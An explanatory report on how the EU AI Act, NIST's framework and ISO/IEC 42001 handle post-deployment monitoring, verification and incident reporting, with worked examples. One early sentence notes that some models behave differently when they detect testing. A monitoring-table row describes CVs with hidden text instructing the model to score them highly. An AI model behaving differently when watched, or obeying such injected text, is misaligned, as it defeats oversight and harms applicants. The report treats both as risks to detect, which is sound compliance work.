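# Continuous monitoring and independent verification of deployed AI systems: what the EU, NIST and ISO frameworks require

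## What are continuous monitoring and independent verification, and who asks for them?

Continuous monitoring of an AI system means measuring how it behaves after people start using it. Independent verification means that someone with no stake in the result checks the system or the organisation behind it. Software engineers were running automated checks on live systems well before the current generation of AI models, and product-safety law has long relied on outside inspectors. Three frameworks now call for some form of these checks in AI: the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

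Face recognition shows why anyone would ask for checks after deployment. Suppose a police force buys a system that searches recorded footage from a railway station for people on a wanted list. On the developer's test images, the system wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand, which the force accepts. The station has 100,000 passengers a day, so at that rate the system flags about 100 innocent people daily. In winter the light gets worse, somebody replaces two cameras with cheaper ones, and the error rate triples, to about 300 people a day. The software hasn't changed, and the test report is still accurate about the conditions of the test. These numbers are illustrative, but the European Commission, in its published answers to questions about the AI Act, lists camera quality, light and distance among the factors that can significantly affect accuracy, and warns that even a 0.1% error rate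 matters in places like train stations.

A better test would have included winter light, but no developer can list every condition in advance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, notes that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, without the variety of real users. AI systems can also produce different outputs from the same input, so one correct answer in a test doesn't show that the system will answer correctly again. Some models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested.

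The number of trials also limits what testing can show. If a system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The bound holds only as long as the uses resemble the trials.

### What counts as monitoring

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'", including tracking, evaluation and information gathering. The monitoring period starts once a system is at least partly in operation, so a pilot in one branch office would count. In practice, "continuous" covers anything from an alarm that goes off within seconds to a yearly review.

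Diligence explains only part of that range. Alarms work only for things that can be measured immediately, such as response times or the share of job applicants that a screening tool rejects. Checking whether the tool rejected the right applicants requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers to compare its outputs with. For a hiring tool, those may take a year to emerge, and for rejected applicants they may never emerge, since nobody sees how they would have done in the job. A company can therefore have excellent live dashboards and little idea whether its system is still accurate. If it relies only on a careful annual review, it may discover that the system has been wrong for eleven months.

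Article 72 of the AI Act, as Springlex's *Article 72* (2024) reproduces it, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" over a system's lifetime, but sets no interval. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency among the field's open questions.

### Who verifies, and what they look at

In a first-party check, a maker tests its own product. In a second-party check, a customer tests what it buys, and in a third-party check, a body outside both does the testing. The distinction matters because these testers have different incentives and access. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Customers have better incentives than makers, but they often cannot see the training data or the model's internals. Outside bodies have no product to sell, but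 the maker often pays them.

What the checker examines matters at least as much. In the railway station example, a checker who reads documents could confirm that a test report exists and covers the right topics. An auditor of the police force's processes could ask whether anyone was responsible for retesting the system after a change of cameras. Only someone who ran the system on winter footage would find the tripled error rate. An organisation can therefore pass an honest audit of its procedures while one of its systems performs badly. A buyer learns little from the words "independently verified" without knowing who did the verifying and what they examined.

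### Three frameworks with different legal force

Most regulators that have addressed AI have issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations, as Smuha observes in the *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU instead adopted binding rules in the AI Act, which applies to any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The highest fine, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of global turnover, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act compliance deadlines*. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is lower. Authorities can also order a company to correct a system or take it off the market.

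NIST's framework is guidance. A company that ignores it breaks no law, and NIST does not issue fines or certificates. But US federal agencies must meet monitoring requirements set by a White House budget office memorandum.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but an organisation that adopts it can seek a certificate. The standard specifies an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. A certification body audits the organisation against the standard. ISO (2025) published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, in July of that year. It sets requirements for certification bodies, which are in turn assessed by accreditation bodies. All of these checks concern how an organisation manages AI.

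| | EU AI Act | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers and deployers within the law's scope | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule demands it | Organisations that choose to adopt it |
| What they watch | Mainly high-risk systems in use | AI systems and their risks | The organisation's management of its AI |
| Who checks | The provider; for some systems a notified body; public authorities | The organisation, or whomever it invites | Internal auditors, then a certification body |
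| What follows from failure | Fines, orders to correct, removal from the market | No penalty from NIST | Loss or refusal of the certificate |

### Providers, deployers, high-risk systems and models

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and the bank that uses the tool is a deployer. The bank sees the tool at work every day, but the developer has the main duty to collect and analyse data on its performance, and may have very little data unless the bank shares it.

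Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system may be high-risk because it serves a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and biometrics. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. A system may also be high-risk because it is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, as with some medical software. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so the same technology can be high-risk in a recruitment tool and unregulated in a spam filter.

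A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, and other companies build it into their own systems. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and providers of such models have extra duties. If the CV-screening tool runs on another company's language model, three companies share responsibility for what happens to an applicant, and any of them can make a change that alters the result.

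### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions due to apply in stages. The rules for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a larger package that also covered data protection and cybersecurity law. As the law firm White & Case recounts in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers split off the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. According to its recitals, the delay was needed because technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule.

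The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which adds the later deadlines for older systems.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | General application: every provision without a date of its own |
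| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems (formerly 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (formerly 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Compliance deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases |

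Descriptions of the Act from before July 2026, including official ones, therefore tend to give the wrong high-risk dates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was published when incident reporting was still expected to start in August 2026.

### Do the monitoring and reporting duties already apply?

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both are in Chapter IX of the Act. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates of application, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III but not Chapter IX. On a literal reading, both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Some reference works record the same thing. The heading of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the August date, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act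 including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both articles as in force.

This is correct if Article 113 is read alone, but it is very hard to find a provider that the two articles bind today. Both concern high-risk AI systems, and no system can have that legal status until Article 6 applies, which is in the postponed Section 1. Even if a system did have that status, monitoring under Article 72 could not yet serve its purpose, which is to let providers evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems, because those requirements are in the postponed Section 2.

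Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act (apart from its prohibitions) applies to the system's operators only once its design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system on sale in December 2026 is in this group. The drafting is a little loose, because the paragraph refers to "the date of application of Chapter III" and that chapter has several. But the recital explaining it refers to the date on which the relevant provisions apply, which for a high-risk system almost certainly means the date the high-risk rules start to apply.

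The omission of Articles 72 and 73 from the list of postponed provisions could mean that lawmakers did not want to postpone them, but other parts of the Omnibus suggest that they saw no need to list them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which is three months before the Annex III date and more than a year after the monitoring duty would start if it were not postponed. The Omnibus also removes machinery from most of the Act's direct scope and requires the Commission to add equivalents of several high-risk provisions, including Articles 72 and 73, to machinery law. Those equivalents must apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to match the start of the high-risk rules.

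Public bodies read the law the same way. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates the incident-reporting duty to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The Commission's list of what authorities have enforced since August 2026 covers general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy, but doesn't mention high-risk monitoring. Articles 72 and 73 therefore seem to be formally applicable but to have no practical effect before the 2027 and 2028 dates.

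Even then, they will not cover every system. The exemption for older systems applies to a "type and model", so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. A CV-screening tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale for years with no duty under Article 72, as long as its maker does not change the design. This fits poorly with the reasons for monitoring, since the error rate in the railway station tripled without any change to the design. The exemption also gives makers some reason to delay a needed redesign. It is shorter for police face recognition, because systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

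## What must be monitored under the EU AI Act?

Once the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 for Annex III systems, a provider will have to monitor each high-risk system it sells for as long as the system is in use. Article 72 sets out this duty but specifies no metrics, thresholds or intervals, so most of the practical choices fall to the provider.

### What Article 72 asks of providers

Providers must "establish and document" a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. Here, "system" means a set of activities rather than a piece of software. The law firm CMS describes it as everything providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their products, so that they notice any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A customer hotline, a spreadsheet and a monthly meeting might be enough for a simple tool, but would hardly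 be enough for software that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first.

According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the performance data that a provider gathers over a product's lifetime must allow it to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems. A tool can be fast, popular and accurate and still fall out of compliance, for example if an update stops it from recording its decisions.

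According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, the duty exists so that providers learn from experience and correct faults in time, especially in systems that continue to learn after release. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", and the recital explains that this includes other devices and software. A hiring tool, for instance, may get its applicants from an advertising system that shows the vacancy mostly to men. Even if the tool ranks every applicant fairly, few women will reach the shortlist.

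Police forces can withhold sensitive operational data, but the maker of the face recognition system in the railway station would still have to monitor the system, because the exemption covers only the data. However, the records that would reveal a tripled error rate, such as whom the system flagged and whether officers had the right person, are probably the ones a force would call sensitive. Public authorities get somewhat more information than the maker does. The deployer rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page require police who search recorded footage to document each use, show the file to regulators on request and report on their use every year, though they can leave out sensitive operational data here too.

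Some companies that already monitor their products under other laws, such as makers of medical software, can add the elements the AI Act requires to their existing monitoring plans if the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same option for systems in point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The European Union's Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act's requirements need not apply to those products.

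### Which requirements can a provider measure in use?

The requirements for high-risk systems are in Section 2 of Chapter III, mainly Articles 9 to 15. The Act does not sort them by how easily a provider can measure them, so the table below is an interpretation.

| Requirement | What data from use can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Harms and misuse that nobody foresaw | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
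| Data governance (Art. 10) | Whether current inputs still resemble the training data | How carefully the provider chose and labelled the training data |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Whether the live version matches the documented one | Whether a regulator could follow the documents |
| Logging (Art. 12) | Whether the logs are complete | Events that the designers never chose to log |
| Transparency (Art. 13) | Questions and mistakes that point to unclear instructions | What silent users misunderstood |
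| Human oversight (Art. 14) | How often people change an output, and how long they take | Whether they thought about the outputs they accepted |
| Accuracy (Art. 15) | Error rates where correct answers become known | Error rates where they never do |
| Robustness (Art. 15) | Failures under conditions that have occurred | Behaviour under conditions that have not |
| Cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Attacks that someone noticed | Attacks that nobody noticed |

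Human oversight is the hardest to judge from numbers. If recruiters change only 2% of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the recruiters may be accepting them without reading. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that overseers miss wrong outputs, fail to intervene effectively and sometimes introduce their own errors. It also notes that some failures are visible only in aggregate. A recruiter who handles one vacancy cannot see that a tool disadvantages older applicants across thousands of vacancies, so someone has to look at the combined figures.

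Ordinary logs are also a poor record of oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and error messages are not enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. This goes further than the wording of Article 12, which requires only a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. But the argument is convincing for monitoring, because a provider can't evaluate continuous compliance with the oversight requirement from a log that leaves out what the overseers did.

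The Act does provide a starting point for monitoring accuracy. Providers must test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). Article 72 does not require them to use the same thresholds afterwards, but a provider that accepted a 5% error rate before release would need a good explanation for tolerating 10% a year later.

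### How the data should reach the provider

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The Act sets minimum contents for the logs only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result.

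Even that list would not be enough to calculate the error rate in the railway station. It includes the images that produced a match but not the number of faces searched, so nobody could work out how many passengers in a thousand the system wrongly flags. It also includes the names of the people who verified a match, but not what they concluded. If the system misses a wanted person, there is no match to record. The general rule in Article 12 may well require fuller logs, but it lets the provider decide what to log. *Record keeping*, a practical guide for developers, suggests logging inputs, outputs, expected outputs, changes by users and breaches of performance thresholds.

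Providers must keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26 has a matching rule for deployers. Which of them controls the logs depends largely on the system's technical design. A provider that runs a hiring tool on its own servers probably holds the logs, but if each employer installs the tool, the logs are spread across all of those employers.

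Deployers must also monitor the system, based on the provider's instructions for use, and inform the provider "where relevant". A provider that wants deployers to watch for something specific should therefore include it in the instructions. If deployers have reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

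The provider must then use what it learns in its risk management, which Article 9 describes as a continuous process over the system's whole lifecycle. Providers must evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data, but the duty to adopt measures mentions only the known and foreseeable risks identified in an earlier step. In practice, this small gap in the drafting probably closes at the next review, when a risk that monitoring has revealed is a known risk.

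If a provider has reason to think that its system no longer complies, it must immediately correct the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, the provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. It has to investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authorities only if the system also presents a risk. A provider that finds and repairs incomplete logs may therefore not have to tell a regulator.

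### Where the chain can break

The monitoring requirements are weakest where providers depend on deployers for data. Article 72 refers to data which "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". Neither article entitles a provider to regular data from its customers. A provider can ask for the data in its contracts, but a large customer can refuse.

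The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. The Act doesn't require a similar agreement between providers and deployers.

Even with a written agreement, a provider may lack information about the model inside its product. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that uses another company's language model. They turned the Act's requirements into a checklist and looked for questions that the system's provider could not answer alone. Commercial secrecy hides much about closed models, and even open ones are hard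 to interpret. These gaps affect evidence both before release and during use, and the employer using the system faces them too.

Some deployers will have no data to share. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, describes the typical mid-sized company as having a record-keeping policy but no proof that the policy covers its AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. For banks, Article 26 treats the monitoring duty as fulfilled if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law. The exemption is not limited to financial uses, so on a literal reading a bank could rely on it for a CV-screening tool, even though banking rules are an unlikely source of checks on hiring.

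Limits on data sharing also make bias checks harder. The new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they may not pass these data to other parties or give them access. An employer could check its own shortlists for ethnic bias, but could not send the applicants' records to the provider for a combined analysis. It could probably send anonymous totals if the groups are large enough that nobody can identify a person from them. Sex and age are not among the GDPR's special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

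### From a binding template to guidance

Every provider needs a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Article 72 originally required the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements it had to include. The Omnibus replaced the implementing act with "guidance, including a template", due by 2 September 2027, and its recitals describe the template as voluntary.

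Industry had asked for something like this. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), a paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, includes the heading "Allow tailored post-market monitoring". When the European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it wanted to drop the harmonised plan altogether and presented this as "giving businesses more flexibility". The final recital also refers to monitoring that providers can tailor to their organisation.

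There is a good case for flexibility, because exam scoring, border control and medical imaging have so little in common that a single form for all of them would have to be vague. A more detailed form might push companies to measure what it listed, even when another measure would reveal more about their product. Providers that already have monitoring plans under product law would also have had to rearrange them for little benefit.

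But providers now have very little to check their plans against. One maker of a hiring tool might test accuracy every month while a competitor sends its customers a questionnaire once a year, and both could call their monitoring proportionate. A regulator that found the questionnaire inadequate would have to argue from general words such as "relevant" and "systematically", whereas with a binding list of elements it could have pointed to a missing one. Small companies may have had the most to gain from a fixed list, because they can rarely afford specialist lawyers.

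The new schedule makes this worse because it leaves three months between the template and the first high-risk duties, down from six in the original. A provider must decide much earlier than that what its system will log and what data its contracts will require from customers, though three months might be enough to fill in the template. The Commission could publish the template before the deadline, and its list of planned guidelines on IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments, includes post-market monitoring. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission was consulting on which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on the obligations themselves still to come.

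Losing the binding template matters less than losing time. A list of elements would have required providers to include items such as performance indicators, but might well have let them choose the indicators and thresholds. Detailed guidance could do almost as much, and the European quality-management standard EN 18286 may fill in some of the rest. Paragraph 4 is now inconsistent with the amendment, because it still refers to providers merging their AI monitoring into an existing product plan "using the template", as if the template were compulsory.

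### A CV-screening tool sold to 200 employers

Suppose a company starts selling a CV-screening tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules begin to apply. The tool uses another company's language model to extract information from CVs, score the applicants and propose a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision. Like other CV-sorting software, the tool is high-risk.

The tool's 200 customers together receive 25,000 applications a month, and the tool shortlists about one applicant in five. The Act requires a documented plan, systematic data collection and an evaluation of continuous compliance. The metrics, intervals and thresholds below are illustrative, and the Act does not require any of them.

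| What the provider measures | Source of the data | Interval | Threshold for action | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenings with a complete log | The tool's logs | Daily | Below 99.9% | Repair the logging |
| CVs with hidden text that instructs the model to give a high score | Automatic scan | Daily | Any that succeeds | Block the method and rescore |
| Changed results on 2,000 fixed test CVs | Provider's own test | Weekly, and before each model update | More than 40 | Hold back the update |
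| CVs with wrongly extracted information | Staff check 400 CVs by hand | Monthly | 16 or more (8 expected) | Correct the extraction |
| Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, for each job category | Logs, plus data from employers | Monthly | Below 0.8 | Investigate, and restore the earlier version if the tool is at fault |
| Suitable applicants among those rejected | Recruiters reread 500 rejected CVs without seeing the scores | Quarterly | 40 or more (25 expected) | Lengthen shortlists and recalibrate |
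| Planted ranking errors that recruiters notice | Fictitious applications | Twice a year | Fewer than 70% | Redesign the display and retrain recruiters |
| Link between scores and later job performance | Employers' appraisals | Yearly | No visible link | Reconsider whether to sell the tool |

The expected figures come from the provider's tests before release, which found errors in 2% of extracted CVs, equivalent to 8 in a sample of 400. If the error rate stayed at 2%, chance would produce 16 or more errors in fewer than one month in a hundred, so the threshold rarely raises a false alarm. The check on rejected applicants is expensive, but hardly anything else reveals mistakes about people no employer met. The tool rejects 240,000 applicants a year, so if the share of suitable people among them rose from 5% to 8%, another 7,200 suitable people a year would lose their chance of an interview.

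The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short for the yearly check. An employer may not appraise a new employee until a year after the tool scored the application, and by then the log could be gone. The provider in this example keeps its logs for 18 months. Article 19 arguably requires something similar, since the retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but data protection law may limit how long the provider can keep rejected applicants' details.

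Combined data matter most for comparing women with men. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women. An average employer with 125 applicants a month, half of them women, would shortlist about twelve men and nine women and see nothing unusual. Across all 200 employers, the totals would be 2,500 men and 1,875 women, a gap far too large to be chance. The gap might still have a cause other than bias, such as more women applying for the most competitive jobs, so the provider compares applicants within each job category. The 0.8 threshold comes from a US rule of thumb about hiring. EU law sets no such threshold, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a tool is fair.

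In March, the supplier updates its language model. Only 20 of the 2,000 test results change, so the provider accepts the update. In April, the tool shortlists 20% of men and 14% of women for warehouse jobs, so the ratio for that category falls to 0.7. The category has 3,000 applicants a month, half of them women, so about 90 fewer women reach the shortlist than if they were shortlisted at the same rate as men. Staff discover that the new model marks people down for gaps in employment. The weekly test missed this because few of the test CVs contained such gaps.

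Article 20 requires immediate corrective action, so the provider restores the earlier model and informs the employers. Because discrimination threatens a fundamental right, the provider also investigates the cause and informs the market surveillance authority. Under Article 9, it adds employment gaps to the risks it manages. It must also consider whether the case counts as a serious incident, which has its own reporting deadlines, and whether a redesigned model would need a new conformity assessment. Neither Article 20 nor Article 72 expressly requires anyone to reconsider applications from women the tool has already rejected. In its plan, the provider asks employers to reread those applications, which they can do only if they have kept them.

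All of this assumes every employer shares its data. If only 60 do, the warehouse figures for April shrink to about 90 men and 63 women. A provider that compares dozens of job categories will sometimes see a gap of that size by chance, so it may wait another month or two before acting. The 60 that do share are also likely to be the more careful employers, whose recruiters would have noticed a problem anyway. The provider could make monthly data a condition of sale, but it might then lose customers to a competitor that doesn't require it.

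## What must be reported when a deployed system causes serious harm?

The provider in the hiring example had to tell the market surveillance authority that its CV-screening tool was disadvantaging women who applied for warehouse jobs. It may also have had to report a serious incident within a set number of days, depending on the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act and the procedure in Article 73.

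### Four kinds of harm

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. The Omnibus did not change them, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
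- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment counts only if it is serious. Infringements of fundamental-rights law have no such threshold, so on a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting one job applicant is enough. The threshold for infrastructure is unusually high because the disruption must also be irreversible. A day-long power cut is serious, but engineers can usually restore the supply, so it may count only if somebody is badly hurt or property is seriously damaged. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

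The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar but broader definition of an AI incident. It does not require the harm to be serious, and it also covers harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. Without it, a provider could blame the doctor or recruiter who made the final decision. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient. Its examples include a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a clinician acts on it, a loan refusal based on a flawed assessment, and a biased selection procedure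 that disadvantages qualified applicants. In each example, one human decision comes between the output and the harm, and it is less clear how much longer the chain can be.

### Who reports, and by when

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The time limit depends on what happened.

| What happened | Latest time for the report, counted from awareness |
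|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is an act or omission "contrary to Union law protecting the interest of individuals" (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that harms people's collective interests across several member states.

The periods in the table are maximums. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a connection.

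Suppose an emergency call centre uses an AI system to rank calls by urgency. On 3 March the system ranks a call about chest pain too low, the ambulance arrives late and the patient dies. The call centre, as the deployer, knows of the death that day, and the provider hears of it on 5 March. On 8 March the provider's staff read the logs and suspect that the ranking contributed, so the provider must report at once. Without that suspicion, the latest reporting date would be 15 March. It might be 13 March, because the period in Article 73 starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, and the article does not specify when the deployer's awareness is the one that applies.

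An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that knows of a death but sees no connection with its product could argue that the ten-day reporting period has not begun. Latvijas Banka says the draft guidance covers how to assess causality and when a provider becomes aware.

To meet the deadline, a provider can submit an incomplete report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so it can still meet its duty to correct a non-compliant system immediately. For example, it could send a short notice, save a copy of the faulty version and then restore the earlier one.

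Saving a copy is harder if the product runs on another company's language model, since the supplier may withdraw the old version. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations record inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration settings throughout operation, in a form that reveals tampering. These records would preserve some evidence even if nobody could run the old model again.

Since the Omnibus, some providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. This applies mainly to companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems that police forces provide themselves. A model developer that sold its own CV-screening tool would therefore report to the AI Office. The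 provider in the hiring example would report to a national authority because it uses another company's model. The AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty for the models themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this duty may not cover some future incidents.

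### Guidance that is still a draft

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins noted that the draft still contained many placeholders. No final version seems to have appeared by December 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft after the Omnibus changed the dates for high-risk systems.

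According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft describes reporting as an early warning for authorities and a way to hold providers accountable. The European Commission (2025) says the draft also aims to match the OECD's reporting framework "wherever possible". According to Sidhu and colleagues, however, the Commission's template concentrates on identifying the product, through its number in the EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version, while the OECD's framework collects more information about how people were using the system and whether several systems interacted.

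The Commission's template covers causes only briefly and leaves the definitive explanation to the final report, which seems sensible when a provider may have two days to respond. Other parts of the form need more work. For example, Sidhu and colleagues point out that the end date required on the form could mean the date of the repair or the date the harm stopped. In the hiring example, the provider might give the day it restored the earlier model, although the women the tool had rejected were still waiting for someone to reread their applications.

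Sidhu and colleagues also find that the template focuses narrowly on harm to users. A hiring tool, for example, is most likely to harm applicants, but its users are recruiters. If the final form keeps this focus, a provider could complete it correctly and still leave out most of the victims. Sidhu and colleagues propose an alternative template with separate fields for users and non-users, which lets the reporter mark each figure as known, estimated or unknown.

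### Where other laws already require reports

Some providers of Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws and need to report under Article 73 only if an incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins gives the example of critical infrastructure covered by the NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law. The same limit applies to AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. The draft guidance's example of a wrong medical analysis may often fall outside Article 73, because much diagnostic software is a medical device and its maker would report the patient's injury under medical device law.

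This spares companies from reporting the same death twice, but it also means that a single failure can lead to two reports to two authorities. If diagnostic software misses skin cancer more often in patients with darker skin, its maker would report the injuries under device law and the discrimination under the AI Act. In these sectors, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only incidents of the second kind, which are the hardest to recognise. Injuries are far easier to notice because each one has a patient and a date, while the discrimination appears only when someone compares error rates between groups.

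### What an authority can do

An authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days, which may include a recall, withdrawal or sales ban under the EU's general market surveillance rules. The authority must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

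Seven days will rarely be enough to find out why a model failed, so the early measures will often have to be provisional. For a fuller investigation, providers must give the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and if tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This restriction probably matters less for a machine learning system than for ordinary software, because the code alone reveals little about what the model learned from its data.

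If the missing information concerns another company's general-purpose model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

If the authority finds that a system presenting a risk does not comply with the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter limit. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have. For software that runs on the provider's own servers, a recall could mean switching it off.

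If the company does not take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must also take appropriate restrictive measures. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also carry out inspections, appoint outside auditors and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

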